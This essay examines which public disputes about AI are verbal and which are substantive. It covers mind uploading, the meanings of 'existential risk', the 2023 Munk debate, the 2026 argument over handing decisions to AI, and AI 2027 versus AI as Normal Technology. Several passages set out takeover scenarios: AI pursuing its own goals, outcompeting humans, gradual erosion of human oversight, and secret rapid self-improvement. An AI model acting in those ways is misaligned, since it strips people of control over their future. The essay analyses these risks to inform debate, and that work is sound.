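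Danaher also sets out Pigliucci's reasoning as a formal argument: a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to make a working equivalent of the brain, we don't know how, and so it isn't possible. The conclusion is too strong, because we may learn how later. But the disagreement is about facts concerning neurons, not about the word "uploading".

### Would it be conscious?

Chalmers's main argument that a successful upload would be conscious uses the gradual method, in which surgeons replace Dave's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that send exactly the same signals. Since each part does what the old neuron did, Dave goes on talking and acting as before. If he said he was conscious at the start, he will say so at the end. During the replacement, his consciousness must vanish at one step, fade over many, or stay.

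If Dave's consciousness vanished when the surgeons replaced one part of his brain, they could have replaced that part in ten smaller pieces, and we could ask at which piece it vanished. If we keep dividing the pieces, we find either that consciousness fades gradually or that replacing a single neuron, or a bit of one, ends a full mental life. Chalmers considers the second extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white, yet sort coloured balls correctly and believe that nothing had changed. He would be conscious but badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would stay.

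In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen takes this to be the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, but thinks it can fail. One weakness is that Dave would say the same things whether or not his experience was fading, because his words depend on the signals in his head, and Chalmers stipulates that those signals never change. The argument relies on how strange the fading would be, and someone who believes that biology matters can accept that strangeness.

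Pigliucci believes that biology matters, and his favourite comparison is photosynthesis, which he used repeatedly in a 2010 video conversation with Yudkowsky. According to an extract in the blog post *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), he said that a computer can simulate all the chemical reactions, but nobody will get any sugar out of it. The post replies that a brain's product is information, which doesn't depend on the material, just as a novel is the same in paperback or as an audiobook, and a simulated calculator gives real answers.

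Chalmers agrees with half of what each of them says. He writes that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. So whether a simulation is "the real thing" has no general answer, because it depends on what is being simulated. If both sides stopped using the word "simulation", they would still disagree about whether consciousness depends on particular materials, as sugar does, or only on the pattern of causes and effects, as calculation does. The comparisons with sugar and the calculator don't help decide this, because each is a good comparison only if the side using it is already right.

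The blog post's author also argues that if brains could do all their work without consciousness, it would not have needed to evolve, so it probably comes with doing that work. A commenter answered that consciousness could be a side effect, since a clever brain might be easier to make with it than without it. More recently, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* has argued that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On that view, conscious AI is unlikely on the current course of development, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

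If we ban "conscious" and its synonyms, Chalmers and Pigliucci have no words left to state their disagreement, just like the two people who disagreed about mice. Chalmers would again call the dispute bedrock, and Dennett would call it empty. As Chalmers points out, nobody has a "consciousness meter" to show who is right.

### Two subjects in one conversation

The 2010 conversation was supposed to be about whether AI would soon far surpass human intelligence. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced it as "on the Intelligence Explosion", but MIRI's *Index of Transcripts* (2013) lists it as "on consciousness and uploading".

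Yudkowsky wanted to talk about what machines could do, and Pigliucci kept returning to whether they would be conscious. A reader who commented on the photosynthesis post couldn't tell whether Pigliucci thought a computer could behave like a human brain. The post's author thought Pigliucci was agnostic. The reader then pointed out that if a computer can do whatever a brain does, it can also design better computers, and biology no longer matters to an intelligence explosion.

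### Would it be the same person?

An upload could be conscious without being the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. So having the same brain pattern doesn't make someone the same person, even if that pattern is enough for consciousness.

He then gives an argument for each side. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him, leaving a BioDave and a DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the old brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the old brain could turn him into Dave. Pigliucci uses the same argument and concludes that destructive uploading is suicide. He thinks this is a problem to be "dis-solved, not solved".

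On the other side, suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month. It seems absurd to say he dies in any particular month, yet after 100 months none of his old brain is left. If he survives that, he should survive the same process over a few hours or seconds, and it is hard to say why doing it all at once would kill him. Danaher complains that Pigliucci never answers this argument. The complaint is fair, because Chalmers relies on gradual uploading more than on any other kind.

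Both arguments have loopholes. An optimist can say that DigiDave is Dave only when no better candidate exists, though Dave's survival then depends on what happens to a brain in another room. An optimist can also treat the harmless scan as a split. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which surgeons move the two halves of a brain into two bodies. He thought that neither resulting person is identical to the original, but that each has the relation to the original that matters. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages are essential. A ship remains the same ship if carpenters replace its planks over the years, but a replica built from scratch is a new ship.

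A 2009 survey asked 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death. Their answers largely followed their account of what a person is. Those who thought that a person continues through memories and other psychological links favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who thought that a person is a living organism or brain favoured death by 70% to 12%.

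Parfit thought such questions could be empty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and the same rules. Someone who knows all of this already knows everything there is to know, and can only choose whether to call it the same club.

Of the three disputes about uploading, the one about Dave seems the most likely to be verbal. Two of his friends agree that technicians will slice up his brain on Monday and that on Tuesday a computer will run a conscious mind with his memories and plans. If they can't use the terms "same person", "survive", "die" or "Dave himself", they seem to have nothing left to disagree about.

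But Dave wants to know whether he will wake up on Tuesday, and being told that it depends on how people use a word is unlikely to satisfy him. Chalmers says that the question about the ship is in some sense verbal, but that personal survival "runs deeper than that". Some advocates treat uploading as a medical decision. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, calls brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death", and opens with a patient who must decide whether to try an untested operation. People can already pay to have their brains preserved, so they may have to leave instructions that assume a particular theory of survival.

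The answer would matter enormously to Dave, but there may not be one. In his reply to critics, Chalmers considers whether there are deep facts about survival beyond all the facts about brains, memories and streams of experience, and he is a little skeptical. Without such facts, he thinks, there are only various links between a person now and a person later, and perhaps no special reason to care about any of these links, though he finds concern for his own future "impossible to abandon".

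If he is right, a friend who tells Dave "you'll survive" is urging him to care about the upload as he now cares about himself tomorrow. That is an argument about values, or a metalinguistic negotiation over "survive". If there are deep facts, the dispute is bedrock. In either case, Dave's friends would run out of other words for stating their disagreement, so the method of elimination can't show which kind of dispute it is. And if BioDave and DigiDave both claim the house, a court will have to choose a definition whichever view is right.

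### Wolfram and Yudkowsky, 2024

In November 2024, Yudkowsky debated AI risk with Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). MIRI (2025) notes that Yudkowsky objects even to the phrase "AI risk", since nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading for Earth. According to MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram acknowledged that AI could be dangerous but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears.

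The recording lasts 4 hours and 19 minutes. MLST's list of chapters gives a rough idea of how they spent the time.

| Time | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:07–0:20 | Limits on prediction and intelligence | 13 |
| 0:20–0:33 | One species succeeding another, consciousness and value | 13 |
| 0:33–0:40 | Ethics and the moral value of consciousness | 7 |
| 0:40–0:55 | Digital immortality, brain emulation and identity | 15 |
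| 1:02–1:21 | Truth in mathematics and ethics, quantum mechanics | 20 |
| 2:51–4:13 | Goals, alignment and extinction | 83 |

Consciousness, uploading and what would count as a loss took up about 35 minutes, or 13% of the debate, judging by chapter titles, which the speakers may not have followed strictly. All 35 minutes came in the first hour, which frustrated at least one listener. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes Wolfram as running down "rabbit holes" until some time in the second hour, when he began asking about small accidental quirks in a trained system that might cause unwanted behaviour later. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), another listener's blog post, says the two reached a mutual understanding later still, by the fourth hour.

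The detour into succession was more useful than the ones into quantum mechanics and whether a brain emulation would be the same person. None of the three affects the chance that an AI kills everybody, but the question of succession affects how bad that outcome would be. Someone who regards intelligent machines as worthy heirs could accept Yudkowsky's whole forecast and not consider it a catastrophe. That would be a disagreement about values, which no argument about how AI systems form goals could resolve.

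The opening discussion was closer to the subject. It concerned computational irreducibility, Wolfram's idea that for many processes, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. If the idea applies widely, even a superintelligence could not predict the world well enough to control all of it, but people could not predict what the superintelligence would do either.

### What the danger depends on

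If uploads behaved like the people they came from, a company could run a thousand copies of its best engineer, and a copy of an ambitious general might try to seize power. Hanson's forecast and Chalmers's route to AI depend only on this similarity in behaviour, not on whether the copy would feel ambitious or really be the general.

The claim that systems like today's language models could grow capable enough to overpower people doesn't depend on uploading. Someone can be certain that uploading is suicide and still have no reason to think such systems are safe.

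Consciousness matters when people judge an outcome. If everyone uploaded and Pigliucci turned out to be right, nobody would be left to enjoy anything. The uploads would still work, joke and report that they felt fine, so there would be no sign that anything had gone wrong.

The hope that people could stay safe by becoming machines themselves requires the most assumptions. The uploads would have to behave like the originals, be conscious and be the same people. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but he warns that the technology may not arrive in his lifetime. A superintelligent AI might develop it much sooner, but people would first have to survive the arrival of superintelligence.

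## What do the two sides mean by "existential risk" and "losing control"?

In the narrow sense, "existential risk" means the risk that humanity dies out. The wide sense, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses, also includes futures in which people survive but civilization collapses for good, or in which they live under an irreversible dystopia.

A world that machines run forever while keeping people healthy and comfortable is not an existential catastrophe in the narrow sense, because it isn't extinction. Whether it is one in the wide sense depends on how much one thinks people would have lost. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone at a big AI lab who expects superintelligence to rule people permanently. He didn't want this, but he thought it "much better" than what he feared most, which was that everybody might die. The outcome he expects would avoid existential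 catastrophe in the narrow sense but would probably count as one in the wide sense.

Few people in the public argument distinguish these senses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both advocates and critics use the terms loosely. An article by Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. A well-known overview by Hendrycks and colleagues uses both "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying how they differ. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini moves between talking about lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence. Aidan Gomez treats "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing, although "long-term" describes when something happens, not how bad it is.

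Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction, because most of the public discussion is about that. This would make people's estimates easier to compare, but it would leave no name for the future that the lab worker expected. AI leaders were arguing about futures like that one in November 2026.

### One person's numbers

Ines, a hypothetical person, thinks that in any given year AI has a 0.05% chance of killing everybody, a 0.2% chance of either killing everybody or permanently taking away humanity's control over its future, and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills at least a million people. If these chances stay the same every year, she should give the following answers.

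| What AI does | Within 10 years | Within 75 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everybody | 0.5% | 4% | 39% |
| Kills everybody, or permanently takes control from them | 2% | 14% | 86% |
| Causes a disaster with at least a million deaths | 10% | 53% | over 99.9% |

Ines never changes her mind, but a journalist who asked her for "the risk from AI" could truthfully report half a percent or near certainty, depending on the time horizon. In reality the yearly chances would vary. If nearly all the danger came in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, extending the horizon beyond those years would make little difference.

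Published figures get mixed up in the same way. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the risk at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. The paper's introduction calls the outcome an "existential catastrophe", but a few pages later the same 25% is called the probability of extinction. Lohn suspects that imprecise terms cause some of the disagreement about AI risk, and he is probably right. But imprecise terms can't easily explain a 250-fold gap, since changing from the narrow sense to the wide one in Ines's 75-year column multiplies her estimate by only about four.

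### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, four scientists debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, spoke for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The official result afterwards was 64% to 36%, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a three-point win for LeCun and Mitchell. This is weak evidence that they persuaded anybody. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) explains that the voting system broke down, so the audience voted later by email, and von Wendt didn't know how many people had replied. Munk Debates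 (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That doesn't follow from the totals, which would have been the same if 15% had switched from yes to no and 12% from no to yes.

It is also unclear what people were voting on. The motion doesn't define "existential", and "poses" doesn't specify a probability or a date.

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four speakers beforehand for The Hub. He used the wide sense of "existential" with Mitchell, telling her that it generally meant either the end of human civilization or damage so bad that civilization could never get back on course. Mitchell answered in the narrow sense, describing an existential risk as "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity", and neither of them remarked on the change. Tegmark listed three ways in which AI could wipe people out: it could pursue a goal of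 its own, a malicious person could use it to kill, or it could outcompete people, because companies, armies and governments that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't. He called losing control "the first step for a species to go extinct", so for him a catastrophe in the wide sense led to one in the narrow sense.

The definition made little difference with Mitchell, however. When Griffiths later asked her about a world in which machines gradually come to make every decision because they get better results, she said it wouldn't happen, because people are such a large part of what AI does and she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace them. She didn't object that such a world would fall short of "existential". She thought AI could spread disinformation, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but that society was resilient enough to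 absorb such shocks.

### Possible, probable or proven?

The speakers also differed over how strong a case the motion needed. Bengio told Griffiths that the missing ingredients of superhuman AI might take a few years or decades to find, and asked, "can we take a chance?" For him, it was enough that nobody could rule out the danger. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the probability above 10%. LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell wanted evidence, and called the other side's fears ungrounded speculation.

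Lohn uses an example to separate these standards. You are about to roll a six-sided die, but you have seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. If somebody asks how probable a star is, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. If they ask how much your evidence supports a star, the answer is 1/6, because you know of only one side with a star. If they ask how plausible a star is, the answer is 4/6, because you can rule out only two sides. Lohn borrows the terms Belief and Plausibility for the last two answers.

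Roughly, Mitchell was asking for Belief, Tegmark was estimating a probability, and Bengio was arguing from Plausibility. Three people who agreed completely about the die could have an argument like that, and it would be a verbal dispute. As a remedy, Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Two experts can give the same probability of catastrophe while claiming to know very different amounts. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no room for ignorance. Another might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001 is a quarter of the 0.004 that this expert claims to know. The second view gives a government a much better reason to pay for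 research, but neither view settles how much risk the government should accept in the meantime.

Even a careful listener can misunderstand which event a probability refers to. In his summary of the debate, von Wendt first wrote that Bengio put the probability of existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI arriving at all and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

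### What the four still disagreed about

In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Byrnes, an advocate, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. One concerns LeCun's claim that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe. Byrnes compares this to fire. An outsider can say that fires hardly ever spread through a modern city, but that is partly because the fire chief thinks about fires spreading all day. LeCun meant that AI would not destroy humanity once engineers had done their work, and Bengio and Tegmark meant that it might unless somebody did the work, so both claims can be true.

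The speakers also kept changing the subject to dates, language models and policy. Byrnes points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He thinks the risk from AI is very large, but he was weakly against the ban on large training runs that others had recently proposed. So a person can vote for the motion and still oppose the policy that people usually associate with it.

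Without the words "existential", "threat" and "risk", the main disagreements come down to two sentences.

1. Machines considerably smarter than people could exist within about thirty years.
2. If so, their makers will either keep them obedient or stop before building them.

Bengio, Tegmark and LeCun accepted the first sentence, but LeCun's partner, Mitchell, rejected it. LeCun also accepted the second, while Bengio and Tegmark thought nobody could count on it. LeCun and Mitchell were therefore on the same side for quite different reasons, and people who voted no may have agreed about very little.

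Byrnes disagrees with Mitchell about the first sentence. He wrote that thirty years is a long time in AI research, and that nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance is further away than that. AI's progress in software and mathematics since 2023 has made Mitchell's position harder to defend. Byrnes also rejected the demand for a tested mathematical model. He wrote that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, they would take the possibility of being wiped out seriously without such a model. The comparison is fair about the standard of evidence, but it assumes that everybody can see the threat, and Mitchell doubted that there was one.

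LeCun's position depends on the second sentence. He told Griffiths that if safe AI turned out to be impossible, "we're just not going to build it", and gave the example of nuclear-powered cars, which people once seriously planned and then abandoned. He also said he had a potential design for safe AI that nobody had built, "so we don't know if it works". Byrnes thinks the design would produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people, and that if LeCun accepted this, he would have to give up many of his other arguments. Whether the design would be safe therefore looks like a substantive technical question on which much of their disagreement depends.

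Steven Pinker has given much the same advice about a doomsday computer: "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument because it assumes that people will have several chances to stop. They observe that the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause applied the same principle. LeCun and the letter's signatories agree that humanity can stop. Tegmark, who led the call for a pause, thought commercial pressure had already overridden earlier precautions. LeCun thought companies had no incentive to build dangerous machines because nobody would want them. The two disagree about how companies behave, not about what "existential" means.

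### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talking about extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and bias. Many critics say the same. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns the attention of companies and lawmakers to the future. Second, if it does those things, it draws attention away from present harms.

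They find little support for either step. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which could have caused both the investment and the fear. Technology executives dominated policy long before anyone worried about extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. According to a review they cite, interest in AI ethics and funding for it grew or held steady as talk of extinction increased. They grant some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

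This evidence is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. Attention to present harms may have grown and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction may also have increased that attention, since frightening people about AI might make them more interested in all of its effects. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

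If both sides gave up the word "distract", they could ask whether talk of extinction leads governments, journalists and voters to do less about bias, privacy and misinformation. Disagreement about that is substantive because it concerns cause and effect. Experiments can partly answer the question by comparing people who have read about extinction with people who haven't, but we would learn less from them about what lawmakers do.

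Even if the answer is yes, one would still have to decide whether the loss was worth it, and Byrnes argues that this depends on the question the motion raised. Some distraction from other serious problems is justified if AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everybody within fifty years, as he believes, but any distraction is a waste if the chance is practically zero. People who agreed on the probability could also disagree about how to weigh harm to people now against a danger to everyone later. So the argument about distraction involves facts, forecasts and values, but it fails Chalmers's last check as a way of settling the motion, because AI could be a threat even if talking about it did nothing but harm.

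### Handing decisions to machines

Tegmark's worry about people losing control without a war came up again in an Axios report on November 25, 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources said some employees believed humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. Critics called this a slippery slope to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

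Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said letting AI complete a particular task was different. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, and he called his view of those "mixed". He thought more automation could save lives, but that people might need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI, or slow some uses so that workers could adapt.

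Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the dispute is partly about what it means for AI to "take over" decisions. Earlier that month, Altman had called a gradual handover of society a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best, because people already let AI make some decisions whenever they ask it to write a program.

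If nobody may say "surrender", "control", "agency" or "handover", the speakers have to choose between more exact descriptions:

- An AI does a whole job, and a person decides whether to give it another.
- An AI makes decisions that bind other people, such as who gets a hospital bed, but people can overrule it or switch it off.
- An AI has the final say over how society is run, and people can't take that power back.

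Every company involved sells the first, and Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject the last. Amodei's distinction works well for those two, but several of his remarks that Mills collected fall between them. He had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. He had also described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, which is closer to governing than to driving a car. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

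That last remark raises a question of values that no definition can settle. Suppose an AI would make a public decision better than any elected council, by the council's own standards. According to Mills, some people think it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse its help. Amodei wrote that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Someone could accept both statements for decisions about hospital beds but find that they conflict for decisions about taxes or war.

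People also disagree about what will happen. Suppose a hospital lets an AI assign its beds, with a doctor who can overrule it. Patients do worse each time the doctor does so, so after a few years the doctor stops. After twenty years nobody on the staff knows how to assign beds, and the hospital can no longer sensibly use its right to overrule the AI. If most institutions went the same way, people could end up close to the last item on the list without anybody having chosen it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks much of the industry expects something like this. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told an audience at Harvard that people share this "silent consensus" because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. So a report that somebody "believes in" handing over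 decisions may mean that they expect it, want it, or both.

Some of the argument is about sincerity. Williams thinks, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that they support a handover. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Outsiders could check that charge by comparing what the companies let their systems do without approval. All the companies have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, including Anthropic, which had gone public the week before.

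Mowshowitz thinks agreement among the chief executives settles very little, because none of them has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of machines far more capable than humans. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to a handover that he knows of is either worse or would not last long. If he is right, anyone who calls a handover a terrible idea ought to oppose building superintelligence. Amodei and Altman could reject that conclusion by describing an arrangement in which people keep the final say and explaining why it would survive competition.

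## What divides AI 2027 from AI as Normal Technology once the terms are agreed?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which people keep the final say. They argue that this will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, because AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Twelve days earlier, Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which machines overtake people within about two years. The two texts soon became the standard opposing views in arguments about AI.

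Seven months later, authors from both sides wrote an essay together, in which they agreed on a definition of "strong AGI" and on eleven claims about the future and policy. They had thus done much of what the method of elimination requires, but they left other words undefined, and two of those now matter a good deal.

### A scenario and an essay

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Most of it is a story in which, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race with a lot of corporate espionage.

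A story full of dates and details is less likely to come true than a vague one. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team accepted this because they wanted to offer specific hypotheses. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, so he then gave even odds of it happening by about that date.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a causal account instead of a story. They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages, and Narayanan gives an example of each in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers build a language model, a company turns it into a code editor, individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and eventually society adapts to extremely personalized software. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model doesn't remove all of them. In their newsletter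 of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can transform the world. They admit in the newsletter that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted one that showed what they were arguing against. A favorable review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, expects the phrase to cause "constructive misinterpretation". The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the machines Narayanan describes would start a debate about whether they are conscious and should have legal rights, which electricity never did. If Narayanan and the post predict the same machines, they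 disagree about a label.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use the word "normal" to make three claims at once. "AI is normal technology" describes today's AI, predicts its foreseeable future, and prescribes how people should treat it. Someone can accept the description and reject the prediction, which is roughly what *AI 2027* does.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who found it disappointing took a new interest in "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, thought this was strange. The essay predicts slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so the strength of a new model shouldn't change how many people agree with it. These readers had apparently taken "normal" to mean that AI was about to stop improving, so their agreement with the essay was only verbal, of the kind Chalmers describes.

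### Counting users or counting hours

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures in the newsletter by asking what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Nearly a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

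Much of this dispute is verbal, because one side mostly counts the people who use AI and the other looks at how much they use it and for what. Both can cite the same study, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Without the words "adoption" and "diffusion", the two sides would still disagree about whose use of AI matters. Narayanan and Kapoor look at institutions such as hospitals and courts, where errors do serious harm and most predictions about individuals still come from simple statistical models. The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users determine the pace of change, and focuses on AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready. If the danger begins inside such a company, caution in hospitals won't do much to delay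 it.

### "Power" instead of "intelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not talk about intelligence. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that it is poorly defined, especially for comparisons between species, and can't be measured on a single scale. They think the effects of AI depend on power, "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have far more power than their ancestors did because they have better tools, and AI can be one of those tools.

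The reply borrows from a 2017 paper that jokingly uses the same kind of reasoning to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though it's unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is, since that depends on whether one compares height, weight or volume. In the same way, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

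This is a good answer to the claim that a vague word can't describe a real difference. It doesn't show that the difference is the one that matters, which was the other half of the complaint. The AI Futures Project itself isn't sure how much depends on this part of the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". "Incoherent" is an objection to the word, but "impossible" is a claim about the world, and they offer two forecasts that would test it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance sets a limit in both areas and that people are already close to it.

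The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting ability has some limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Professional pundits once looked like the best forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock found a small group of amateurs who did better, and later people worked out how to combine many forecasts into one that beat most individuals. Human ability evolved on the savanna, where nobody needed to predict elections, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had brought it to the highest level possible.

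Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this missed their point, because they don't think biology sets human ability. They had meant trained teams with polls and software, and they said AI will often make such teams better. This clears up the misunderstanding but makes the forecast harder to test, because a human team that may use the latest AI can keep up with it by copying its answers. The forecast is only meaningful if both sides agree in advance which tools the people may use. The phrase "simple automated tools" in the original essay partly specifies them.

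### How opponents came to write together

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. According to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the Asterisk essay that came out of the workshop, they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the essay from his conversations with both camps, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote it until all of them were satisfied.

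They define strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. This definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI that other researchers have proposed.

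With that definition, both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. When AI takes over one of today's tasks, the person who did it can usually move on to another, but strong AGI would also be better than people at switching to new tasks. That follows from the definition, so agreeing to it doesn't commit anyone to much about the world. But the agreement turns a dispute about the word "normal" into a question about whether and when someone will build strong AGI.

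They agree on several other claims for quite different reasons.

| Shared claim | Why the *AI 2027* authors accept it | Why Narayanan and Kapoor accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They expect it a few years later | They don't expect it any time soon |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | They expect something far more important to follow very soon | They expect it to spread like earlier general-purpose technologies |
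| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend | They think strong AGI will defeat other safeguards | They think it helps, alongside other safeguards |
| Rapid self-improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | They expect rapid self-improvement | They think outside bottlenecks could prevent it |

In the first row, both sides agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but with very different degrees of confidence. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April 2025. Someone with a median of 2030 may well see a 40% chance of strong AGI before 2029, and would still answer "probably not", as would someone who puts the chance at 1%.

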